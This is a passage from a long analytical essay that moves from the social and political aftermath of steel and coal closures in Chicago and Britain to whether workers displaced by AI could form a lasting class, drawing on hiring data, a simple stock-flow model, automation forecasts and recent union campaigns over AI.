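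The district had been much like a pit village. Walley, in *A World of Iron and Steel*, describes grandparents who lived across the alley, and women who kept the churches, schools and ethnic clubs going. Her grandfather worked in an iron foundry for more than 45 years and strongly supported the union. In 1937 he was at the protest outside Republic Steel where police killed ten people. But he also hated other ethnic groups, and she writes that he never put the plight of "the working man" above those prejudices. Many white union members in Detroit were likewise both loyal to their union and prejudiced.

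After the mills closed, churches, restaurants and other meeting places began to close too, according to SAPIENS's *Life and Death After the Steel Mills*. MIT News' *Hard times in Chicago* reports that Chuck Walley later worked as a tollbooth attendant, janitor and security guard. Many steelworkers believed employers turned them down because they had belonged to a union. The industrial firms that remained in the district typically employed 20 to 50 people, often without a union. Across the state line in Indiana, the Gary Works cut its workforce from about 30,000 to 5,000 but still made as much steel as before.

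About 800 Wisconsin Steel workers died within a decade, many of them after struggling with alcohol. Accounts differ on whether that was out of 3,400 workers or 2,400, and neither figure shows how many would have died anyway. Better evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where Sullivan and von Wachter found that the death rate of long-serving male workers rose by at least half in the year after they lost their jobs.

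Some Wisconsin Steel workers did organise. Frank Lumpkin, a Black steelworker, led the Save Our Jobs Committee, which spent about seventeen years protesting and suing for lost pay and pensions and won settlements of roughly $19 million. The committee lasted because its members had a shared claim against particular companies. Workers who left other mills had different claims or none, so the committee had no obvious way to grow into a wider movement.

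### Work and poverty in Black neighbourhoods

By the time the mills closed, about a third of steelworkers in the Chicago region were Black and another third were Mexican American. Many had only recently gained senior positions, and Walley reports that they suffered most from the closures. The sociologist William Julius Wilson based a theory of urban poverty on job losses like these in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) and *When Work Disappears* (1996).

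Wilson argued that Black men in northern cities had depended heavily on factory jobs, so they lost more than others when factories closed or moved to the suburbs. At about the same time, as housing barriers weakened, Black families with steady incomes moved to better districts. The people left behind were poorer, and fewer of their neighbours had jobs. Young people therefore knew fewer adults who could recommend them to an employer, and churches and shops lost the families who had supported them. In three Black neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side, 69 per cent of males over 13 worked in a typical week in 1950. By 1990, 37 per cent of males over 15 did. Wilson thought that a neighbourhood where most people are poor but working is very different from one where most are not working.

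The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton replied in 1993 that Wilson had underestimated segregation. If Black families could live in only a few districts, any rise in Black poverty would be concentrated there, even if no better-off families moved out. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since the loss of work explains much of the rise in poverty, which segregation then concentrated in those districts.

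Wilson had used the word "underclass" for people in these neighbourhoods, and other scholars objected to the word more than to his account of jobs. Herbert Gans argued that it lumped together jobless men, single mothers, drug users and others with quite different problems, and marked them all as undeserving. The political scientist Adolph Reed thought it drew attention to poor people's behaviour and away from the government decisions that had harmed them. Wilson partly accepted the criticism and in 1990 proposed "ghetto poor" instead. The dispute matters for class formation because few people will organise under a name that others use as an insult.

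People in these neighbourhoods did act together in politics. In 1982 activists registered voters outside Chicago's welfare and unemployment offices, and the next year a huge Black turnout helped elect Harold Washington as the city's first Black mayor. Unemployment was one of their grievances, but race united most of his voters, and most white Democrats in the city voted for his Republican opponent.

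### How imports and robots changed votes

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied a second wave of job losses, which followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. They measured how much each American local labour market depended on industries where Chinese imports were growing. Changes in American demand might also have raised imports, so they used Chinese sales to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's own factories. They compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th.

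| United States: outcome | Difference in more exposed places |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004 to 2012 | +5.2 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress, 2002 to 2016 | +13.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 point |

The effect on seats was large even though Republicans' share of the congressional vote barely changed, because they gained votes in close districts while Democrats gained them in safe ones. Moderate Democrats had held most of the seats that were lost. The split by race was sharper, with majority-white counties becoming more likely to elect conservative Republicans. In counties where white people were a minority, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by 21.5 percentage points. The same economic shock moved voters in opposite directions, which is roughly the reverse of class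 formation.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong though not definitive. Most of the estimates in the table are only borderline statistically significant, and the researchers warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of a false result. Their figures also describe whole places, and an exposed town contains many voters who never worked in a factory, so the study cannot show whether the laid-off workers themselves changed their votes.

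Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individuals' exposure to robots using surveys from western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. A person's current job might already be a result of automation, so they estimated which jobs someone of that age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

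People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University's summary. That is a large difference, since average support was only about 5 per cent. PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) puts the effect on support for the radical left at about a third of the effect on the radical right. The result held after the researchers allowed for people's views on immigration and their worries about status. But their measure shows who was at risk from robots, which may include people who kept the same job for thirty years.

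### Fearing the loss and suffering it

In *The Declining Middle* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Kurer separated people who feared losing their jobs from people who had lost them. He used surveys that question the same people year after year in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to follow routine workers, whose jobs consist mainly of set procedures, such as assembly or bookkeeping. Some stayed in this work as it declined, and others left by different routes, including unemployment. People who lose their jobs may already differ from those who keep them, so Kurer made the groups more comparable by giving more weight to people whose path was unusual for someone with their history.

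Kurer found that a sense of falling behind others raised support for right-wing populists, but unemployment and severe hardship did not. Workers who kept a threatened job were drawn to socially conservative promises to protect their place in society, while those who lost their jobs responded to more pressing economic needs.

This makes sense if status, the respect others give someone's position, matters separately from income. A machinist who still has a job has something left to defend. He may earn the same wage as ten years ago while graduates pull ahead and his trade stops recruiting. A party that promises to restore the old order offers him the hope of regaining status, which unemployment benefit cannot. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that this is partly why welfare payments have not stopped displaced workers from drifting towards populists. In a survey of 8,234 adults in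 four countries, only about a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the money.

People can also end up with lower status than their parents, as when a steelworker's son works as a security guard. Jacobs and Kayser (2025), in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, compared the occupations of native-born people over 30 in eleven European countries with those of their parents. Falling one step on a four-step scale raised the odds of voting for the radical right by about 16 per cent, and falling three steps raised them by 60 per cent. If 10 per cent of people on the same step as their parents voted that way, about 11 per cent of those who fell one step and 15 per cent of those who fell three would do so. Rising made no clear difference. People who had fallen trusted politicians less and worried more about immigration's effect on the economy, but they were no more hostile to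 immigrants' culture.

Jacobs and Kayser also report that earlier studies have fairly consistently found unemployed people especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, which seems to contradict Kurer. Both findings could be true of different people, because surveys of party choice usually describe those who voted, and unemployed people who still vote may be angrier than those who have stopped.

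*Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, from the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, reports that people who had ever lost a job were 9 per cent less likely to vote than those who had never been unemployed. The gap was 13 per cent where unemployment was low but only 6 per cent where it was very high. This suggests that shame keeps people from voting, and that the shame weakens when their neighbours are out of work too, as it did in the 1930s. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), which followed British people from 1991 to 2020, found a smaller effect, equivalent to about two percentage points of turnout. This is probably the better estimate, because part of the difference in turnout between the two groups existed before anyone lost a job.

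American counties where large employers announced layoffs between 1996 and 2024 fit this pattern too. Turnout there fell slightly relative to similar counties, and the Democrats did slightly better. Import competition, however, seems to have raised turnout. This may be because the slow decline it causes worries a whole town, including people who still have jobs, while a layoff mostly hurts the people who are laid off.

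Brazil is an exception to the pattern of withdrawal. In *Job Loss and Political Entry*, Barros and Schmeißer (2024) linked employment records to party records and studied workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. These workers became over 12 per cent more likely to join a party, and up to 28 per cent more likely to run for local office in later elections. Very few people run for office, so even a 28 per cent increase means few additional candidates. Council seats also pay a salary, which gives people who are out of work a good financial reason to run.

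### Why did the displaced form no party?

The largest campaigns came before the closures. British miners struck for a year in 1984 and 1985 to stop pits from closing, but the government had built up coal stocks, and other fuels covered much of the remaining shortfall. Once a pit had shut, its miners kept the union's songs, banners and memories but no longer shared an employer.

Many industrial workers went into other work. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, found that the fall in routine work in the United States was concentrated in a few demographic groups, which also accounted for much of the growth in low-paid manual service work and joblessness. Someone who becomes a cleaner or a driver has a new boss and new grievances, and may stop thinking of himself as a displaced steelworker. Others had little to protest about. *Job Polarization and Labor Market Outcomes for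 Older, Middle-Skilled Workers* found that only half of older Americans' moves from middle-skill to low-skill jobs followed a layoff or meant going part-time, and that changes in pay were modest.

Others left the labour force. Kurer notes that many routine workers stay in their jobs until early retirement, so their occupations shrink mainly because people leave them sooner and fewer young people enter, as happened to the Victorian bootmakers. In Britain the number of working-age people on incapacity benefits rose from under a million in the late 1970s to about 2.5 million by the 1990s, with the highest rates in old industrial areas. Mining had ruined many people's health, but the geographers Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill showed that many claimants would probably have been working in a stronger local economy. In the United States, Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that import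 competition raised spending on disability benefits more than thirty times as much as spending on the programme meant for workers displaced by trade. Officials award disability benefits individually and on medical grounds, so a former miner who claims them has to show that he can't work, which makes it awkward for him to march for jobs.

Migration only partly explains the change in workers' politics, because many people stayed. *Why people stay after local economies collapse*, in the Chicago Defender, describes how falling house prices trapped homeowners in Southeast Chicago and how family ties gave them a reason to remain. But those who left were often young or had better prospects, and they might have become organisers if they had stayed. Walley left at 16 on a scholarship to a boarding school.

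The people who stayed also had older identities to fall back on. In a theoretical model by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, an economic shock can strengthen people's attachment to a national or ethnic group. Such a theory would predict the racial split that Autor and colleagues found. But not everyone turned right. In an early look at local results from 2016, Walley found strong support in her old neighbourhood for the left-wing candidate Bernie Sanders in the Democratic primary. She thinks many former industrial households were swing voters who mainly wanted to overturn an economic system that had failed them.

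Hard times do not always favour the right. In the 1930s they produced broad support for the New Deal, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The political implications of bad jobs and the decline of unions* (2025). Piero Stanig, one of the researchers behind the robot study, suspects that the decline of unions partly explains the difference, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. This is plausible because unions blamed employers for their members' troubles and gave members a reason to cooperate with people they might otherwise have disliked. But unions also lost members because the factories closed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

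Durham, where the coal owners broke the miners' union in 1844, later became a stronghold of the labour movement. In 1919 it elected the first Labour-controlled county council. By the council election of May 2025, the county's last colliery had been closed for three decades, and most of the people who voted had never worked in a mine. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, won 65 of the 98 seats.

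## Is AI producing a displaced group large and lasting enough to become a class?

AI has not yet produced a displaced group large enough, or out of work for long enough, to become a class. Since late 2022, employers in several countries have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, but researchers have found no wave of layoffs. Office work may now be following nineteenth-century British bootmaking, which shrank mainly because young men stopped entering the trade.

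### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could do. They looked at how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

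Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19 per cent fewer young people than if they had grown as fast as the rest. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

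Layoffs do not explain the gap. Since 2022, young people have left or lost their jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations that AI affects most as in those it affects least. The two groups differed in how many young people they hired.

It is less certain that AI caused this. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the study had a flawed diagnosis, and higher interest rates are one rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap has widened from 15 to 19 per cent in the past year, long after interest rates peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright rather than as an aid. Education is a harder problem. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points behind once the researchers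 adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had degrees. Either something else has hurt graduates, or AI has hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, and these data cannot separate the two explanations. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

Researchers elsewhere have found similar patterns, although Canada is different. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to other studies of hiring in the United States and Britain. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports a decline in Sweden that is clearest among software developers and customer service staff. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen most in the occupations where AI can do or assist with the most tasks.

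| Young workers | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ages 22 to 25: number employed, November 2022 to June 2026 | down 11% | up 10% |
| France, ages 21 to 29: permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Canada, ages 15 to 29: hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French fall amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Hires include people who move between employers, and fewer people are moving, so this does not mean that 75,000 more people are out of work. Among people in their twenties, the number of permanent contracts ending fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI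 intensively and other firms. The people who already have these jobs are keeping them, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs that AI is least able to do. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports this finding from a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. The study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi named American tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as competing explanations. In the same study, hiring in occupations that involve a lot of coding dropped from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers then.

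The Bank of Canada found a clearer link with AI among people who were already unemployed. Since 2019, those from occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones, although people lose or leave jobs at about the same rate in both. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can be only part of the reason.

### Lost jobs, missed jobs and worse jobs

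AI could harm workers by ending their jobs, keeping newcomers out of work, or leaving people with worse jobs. Each would produce a different group of people.

A company that lays off a whole department creates a group of former colleagues who lost their jobs on the same day. Wisconsin Steel's workers could campaign together for seventeen years because they had a claim against particular companies. Some employers have announced layoffs that they attribute to AI, but DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, cautions that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies with other causes.

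Young people who never get a first job are not, strictly speaking, displaced workers, because they had no job to lose. They also have no former colleagues and no employer to blame, and a rejected applicant can seldom tell whether AI, a better candidate or a hiring freeze was responsible. They could still become part of a displaced class if they remained without work for years.

The American figures give a rough upper limit on the size of this group. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If employment of young people in those occupations had grown as fast as in the others, it would now be about 63, but it is about 51, a shortfall of 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. People of this age are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 per cent of all employees. The number without any work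 because of AI must be much smaller, since many of those who missed these jobs will have found others.

This calculation leaves out people aged 26 and over, and someone who failed to get a job exposed to AI at 24 in 2023 is now about 27. If such people never got such jobs, the gap should gradually appear among workers aged 26 to 30. In firms with records back to 2018, employment of that age group in the most exposed fifth of occupations is about 5 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, which could be chance. In the larger set of firms with records from 2021, the gap is about 7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. This may be an early sign of lasting exclusion, but AI could also have begun to affect slightly older workers directly.

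Call centres provide the best evidence on worse jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show fewer workers than a year earlier. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

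People who leave call centres this way still have employers, workmates and wages, so if they belong to either group, it is the precariat rather than a displaced class. Many can also find other jobs in the same industry. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and that the number is still rising. The Philippine figure can rise despite the global decline Revelio reports because it includes much more than call centres and because companies in rich countries are moving work abroad.

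### Why the length of stay matters

The size of any group that people enter and leave depends on how many enter and how long they remain. Once the numbers entering and leaving have levelled off,

*N = f × T*

where *N* is the share of the workforce in the group, *f* is the share that enters each year and *T* is the average number of years that people stay. If 1 per cent of workers are displaced each year and take six months to find another job, half a per cent are out of work at any time. If they take ten years, 10 per cent are.

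| Share of workers displaced each year | Average stay of six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 6% | 30% |

The size of the displaced group depends on both how many people lose their jobs to AI each year and how long they stay out of work. Around 1900, coal miners made up roughly 5 per cent of Britain's workers, so a class-conscious group does not have to be enormous. If AI displaced 1 per cent of the workforce each year and those workers stayed out of work for five years on average, they would eventually make up the same share. After three years, though, they could make up at most 3 per cent, even if none of them had found another job.

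The average can also hide two different experiences. Suppose that nine in ten displaced workers find a job within three months, while the tenth never works again and has twenty years left before retirement. The average stay is then a little over two years, so a little over 2 per cent of the workforce is displaced at any time. About 90 per cent of them will never work again, although this group made up only a tenth of those who lost their jobs. A displaced class could therefore form even if the great majority of displaced workers soon found jobs. Other people might hardly notice, because nearly everyone they knew who had lost a job would have found another.

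Young people permanently shut out of work could quickly become a large group, even if no one were laid off. If people work for about 40 years, newcomers make up about 2.5 per cent of the workforce each year. If half of each year's newcomers never found work, then after ten years one person in eight of working age would never have had a job. No country is close to this today.

Canada shows how the unemployed become a larger group when people stay out of work longer. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadian workers, attributes more than 89 per cent of the rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. Their longer spells out of work now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023. But the study stresses a shortage of entry-level work in shops, restaurants and hotels, much of which AI can't yet do. Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada’s unemployment rate climbs to 6.7% as hiring stalls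 in October* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployed were still a growing share of jobseekers in October. The overall unemployment rate fell to 6.4 per cent in November, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026).

Being unemployed for a long time can also make it harder to find work. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 fictitious job applications to American employers. Employers were less likely to call back applicants who had supposedly been unemployed for longer, and most of the drop came within the first eight months. The effect was weaker in cities with high unemployment, presumably because employers there had less reason to blame the applicant for a long gap.

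### New work for displaced people

The most reassuring forecast is that the economy will reabsorb displaced workers, as it has after earlier waves of automation. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have predicted those jobs, so our inability to name the new jobs of 2040 is weak evidence that there won't be any.

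Lower costs can also create work in the industry that machines are changing. A company that can answer customers' questions at half the cost may start helping customers it used to ignore, and need people for the difficult cases. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI is fuelling the growth of overseas call centres. Judging by Revelio's figures, this growth is not enough to keep call centre employment rising worldwide, but it may explain why the fall has been only about 5 per cent.

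Most of today's evidence fits this forecast. In the ADP firms, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed occupation groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' gains in less exposed jobs offset most of their losses in exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. If the forecast is right, hiring of young people should recover over the next few years, in the exposed jobs or elsewhere, and most people who lose work should find new work within months.

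A machine that improves can first increase the demand for people's work and later end it. Cheap yarn created jobs for handloom weavers for about a generation, until power looms became good enough to replace them. AI is improving much faster than the power loom did. New jobs can also come too late for the people displaced, or in a different part of the country, as they did for many hand spinners.

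### Insecure work instead of unemployment

The economic historian Aaron Benanav expects people to remain employed but in worse jobs. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he agrees with those who predict mass automation that there is too little demand for labour, but he blames slow economic growth rather than machines. He argues that from the 1970s, too many countries were making the same goods for world markets, so manufacturing expanded more slowly, and no other industry replaced it as a source of growth. If machines were rapidly replacing people, output per worker should have been rising fast, but it had been rising slowly in the decades before he wrote.

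People who lose their jobs in a slow economy can rarely afford to wait for a good one. Unemployment benefits are low or run out, so they drive, clean, deliver or sell things for whatever they can get. Service employers can take on many of them because low pay keeps prices down. The official unemployment rate then stays low, while more and more people want longer hours or steadier work. Insecure work is already normal in much of the world. The International Labour Organization estimates that about two billion people work informally, without the legal protection that usually comes with a job.

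The call centre workers who moved to lower-paid jobs fit this forecast, as do the Pennsylvania workers of the 1980s who were still earning about a quarter less six years after their layoffs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted how many young people they employed rather than their base pay. Their data cover only full-time employees, however, so a graduate who gave up on an office career and now delivers food would not appear in them.

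Benanav's argument against automation as the cause could also weaken, because it relies on slow growth in output per worker, which AI might speed up. *The Weakest Link* attributes part of the weak demand for young Canadian workers to stronger recent productivity growth in several of the industries that employ them, which lets businesses produce more without extra staff. This evidence covers one country over a short period, and AI may not have caused the productivity growth. But even if Benanav is wrong about the cause, he is still right that people who cannot afford unemployment will take bad jobs, whether they lost good ones to a machine or to a stagnant economy.

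This forecast implies moderate unemployment over the next few years, with more part-time, temporary and self-employed work and lower pay for people who change jobs. The displaced group would remain small because most people would leave it quickly, though they might return every year or two.

### Machines that do nearly all the work

The most drastic forecast is that AI and robots will eventually do almost everything people are now paid for. Its supporters accept that earlier machines created new work, but they think people got that work because each machine could do only a few tasks. A power loom could only weave, so people could move to the many tasks that no machine could do. If an AI system can learn any new task as well as a person, and more cheaply, it will take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Retraining would not help for long, because AI could learn the next occupation faster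 than people could.

A common objection is that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, and companies would use it where it was worth the most and leave other work to people. The argument is correct, but it does not establish what the remaining work would pay. If chips and robots kept getting cheaper, the wage at which it made sense to hire a person could fall below what that person needed to live on. Some work might survive because customers want a person to do it, as they may in childcare or sport, or because the law requires one. Such work would have to employ a very large number of people to prevent a displaced class.

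This forecast is difficult to test early. In 2024 the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled work as a set of tasks of varying complexity, which machines gradually learn to do. Wages may keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but if there is a limit to how complex tasks get, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can rise in both cases until machines get close to that limit, so we can't tell from healthy employment figures in 2026 which case we are in.

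If displacement were permanent, *T* would be the rest of a person's working life, perhaps twenty or thirty years. Even a slow inflow would then grow into a very large group. Most of the villagers of Marienthal could expect to work again if the economy recovered, but members of this group would have little prospect of leaving it.

| What to look for by about 2030 | Reabsorption | Insecure work | Full automation |
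|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people | recovers | recovers, mostly in worse jobs | keeps falling, in more occupations |
| Layoffs of experienced workers | remain low | rise in some industries | rise widely once AI can do whole jobs |
| Time spent without work | months | months, but more often | grows every year |
| Pay in the next job | close to the old pay | clearly lower | lower, for those who find one |

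So far, the low rate of layoffs points to workers being reabsorbed, while what happened to the call centre leavers points to insecure work. Full automation would produce long spells without work like those among young Canadians, but so would an ordinary hiring slump.

### When might it happen?

Experts' estimates of when full automation will arrive differ by decades. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that "minimal AGI", which he defines roughly as AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will exist before 2028. In a debate the same month, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

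These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Legg is predicting what a system will be able to do, while Erdil's date also requires machines to take over the work. Between the two, companies have to reorganise, regulators have to give permission, and manufacturers have to build an enormous number of robots. Office workers could therefore be displaced many years before plumbers.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. AI has advanced so much since then that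 neither date is a good guide now, but the 69-year gap suggests that even specialists had no settled view of how automation would reach the whole economy.

Amodei's forecast will be the first that can be clearly tested, because its five-year period ends in 2030. Even 10 per cent unemployment would not show whether a displaced class was forming. The United States reached that level in October 2009, and most of the people unemployed then were working again within a few years.

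## What would unite people displaced by AI, and what would divide them?

Coal miners around 1900 organised with people they already worked beside, lived next to and met in chapel. People displaced by AI would mostly start as strangers. They could find one another more easily than members of any earlier movement, but they would probably lack a common workplace, similar savings and a single opponent. So far, nearly everyone who organises over AI still has a job.

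### Can jobs vanish before an identity forms?

In July 2026 Paolo Natali argued in The New Republic that AI is creating a class that can't unionise, because its members lose their roles "before class identity can form". Earlier workers could organise because they knew they shared a craft, a workplace and an opponent. Natali thinks displaced lawyers, analysts and programmers have no such community. AI is spreading in months, whereas computers took decades, so people may lose their jobs before they find each other. Knowledge workers also tend to see themselves as labour only after they have been displaced. And because companies are hiring fewer beginners, professions shrink as their older members leave. Natali expects the displaced to resemble a diaspora more than a political constituency.

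The point about beginners is the strongest, because it fits the hiring figures for young workers. A programmers' union might lose potential members every year, as the handloom weavers' unions did. The argument about speed is weaker for now, since most people already in jobs exposed to AI are keeping them and have some time to organise. Lawyers and journalists also have strong professional identities, but many of them aren't used to treating their employer as an opponent. The weavers had a strong identity too and still could not keep a union going, so identity may not be the main thing missing.

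Natali also suggests that as more professionals lose work, the shared experience could become the basis for solidarity. He cites research from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in which an idea spread to the majority once a committed 10 per cent held it. But that result comes from a computer model in which the committed minority never wavers and everyone else is open to persuasion, so it is weak evidence about how many displaced professionals it would take to start a movement.

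### Workplaces, neighbourhoods and opponents

Office workers spend less time in the same place than miners did. Americans still work from home on about a quarter of their paid working days, and many want to continue. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) shows a rally that the union at *The New York Times* held in May 2026. Its members wanted guaranteed hybrid work as well as protection from AI, better pay and affordable health care. Seeing less of each other is probably less of a problem for workers who already have a union, but it may make it harder for others to form one.

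People displaced by AI are also unlikely to live near each other. When a pit closed, everyone in the village knew it, but a laid-off copywriter may live between a nurse and a plumber who both still have plenty of work. Call centres are more like pits, because hundreds of people work the same shifts in one building.

Neighbours have organised against AI by opposing data centres. The research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of American projects that local opposition helped block or delay between late March and June 2025. A data centre gives protesters a physical target, as a mill did. But most protesters object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and stopping it would not get anyone's job back.

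Displaced workers would also have to agree on whom to blame. A miner who suspected cheating at the scales knew which company was responsible. Someone who loses work to AI could blame the employer who bought the software, the company that made it, the investors behind both or the government that allowed it. The heads of AI companies are easy to resent because they are far better known than most mill owners were, and some have publicly predicted mass job losses. But they never employed most of the displaced workers, who therefore have no contract to negotiate with them.

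People who still have jobs may come to share this opponent. Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, argues that employers use AI far more often to monitor, control and devalue workers than to replace them. If so, a warehouse packer timed to the second by software could join the same campaign as an illustrator who has lost her clients. That would help the illustrator, but it would produce a workers' movement that includes some displaced people, not a class of displaced people.

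### Unions that acted before the layoffs

Workers can unite before they lose their jobs to AI. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, when chatbots could not yet write a usable screenplay. Their new contract stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI, and from reducing a writer's pay or credit because a script had started as AI output. Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025. Companies now need their consent to make digital copies of their voices or movements, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

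Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, had a contract that required the company to give 60 days' notice of important new technology and to have humans oversee AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of political events, and it later gave subscribers a tool that generated reports. Their union filed a complaint, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract.

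In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 call centre jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

Content moderators at TikTok in London were less fortunate. In August 2025, when they were about to vote on union recognition, the company told hundreds of them that their jobs were at risk as it moved work elsewhere and relied more on AI. TikTok denied that it was trying to prevent the vote. This is close to what Natali describes, except that the moderators already thought of themselves as a group and ran out of time to get legal recognition.

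Layoffs can also start a union. According to Natali, the first certified union at a major American technology company was formed in 2022 at Activision Blizzard, a games company. Its members were testers at Raven Software, a Wisconsin studio owned by Activision Blizzard. They had walked out in December 2021 after the studio dismissed about a dozen of their colleagues, and the following May they voted 19 to 3 to unionise. They were able to unionise because most of the team still worked there.

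These campaigns show that people can organise against AI quickly, but the successful ones depended on a union contract, a tribunal or colleagues who were still employed. Only about one in seventeen private-sector workers in the United States belongs to a union. The agreements also protect people who already have the job. A notice period at Politico doesn't help a graduate whom no newspaper hires, and unions that defend current staff could leave newcomers with fewer openings.

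The screenwriters may offer the most useful model for organising people displaced by AI. They often go months between productions but stay in the same union. A union like that can keep members who are out of work, but it can't create work for them. The number of television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios were making fewer programmes, although the strike had also disrupted that season.

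### Unequal pay and unequal savings

Hewers in the same pit earned different amounts, but few owned much. Office workers who lose similar jobs may have much less in common. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, which classed 11 of 321 American occupations as highly exposed to AI. After 2023, real wages in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in jobs with low exposure. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the highest-paid quarter saw no significant effect. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 11 occupations. But if the pattern is real, low-paid workers such as call centre agents have a grievance that their well-paid managers do not share.

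AI may also make workers' abilities more alike. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a customer support study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by about 30 per cent among less experienced or less skilled agents. In a separate experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. The assembly line also levelled skills, and car workers then organised whole plants instead of single trades. But similar abilities would not give people similar wealth, and Leigh expects the owners of capital to gain most.

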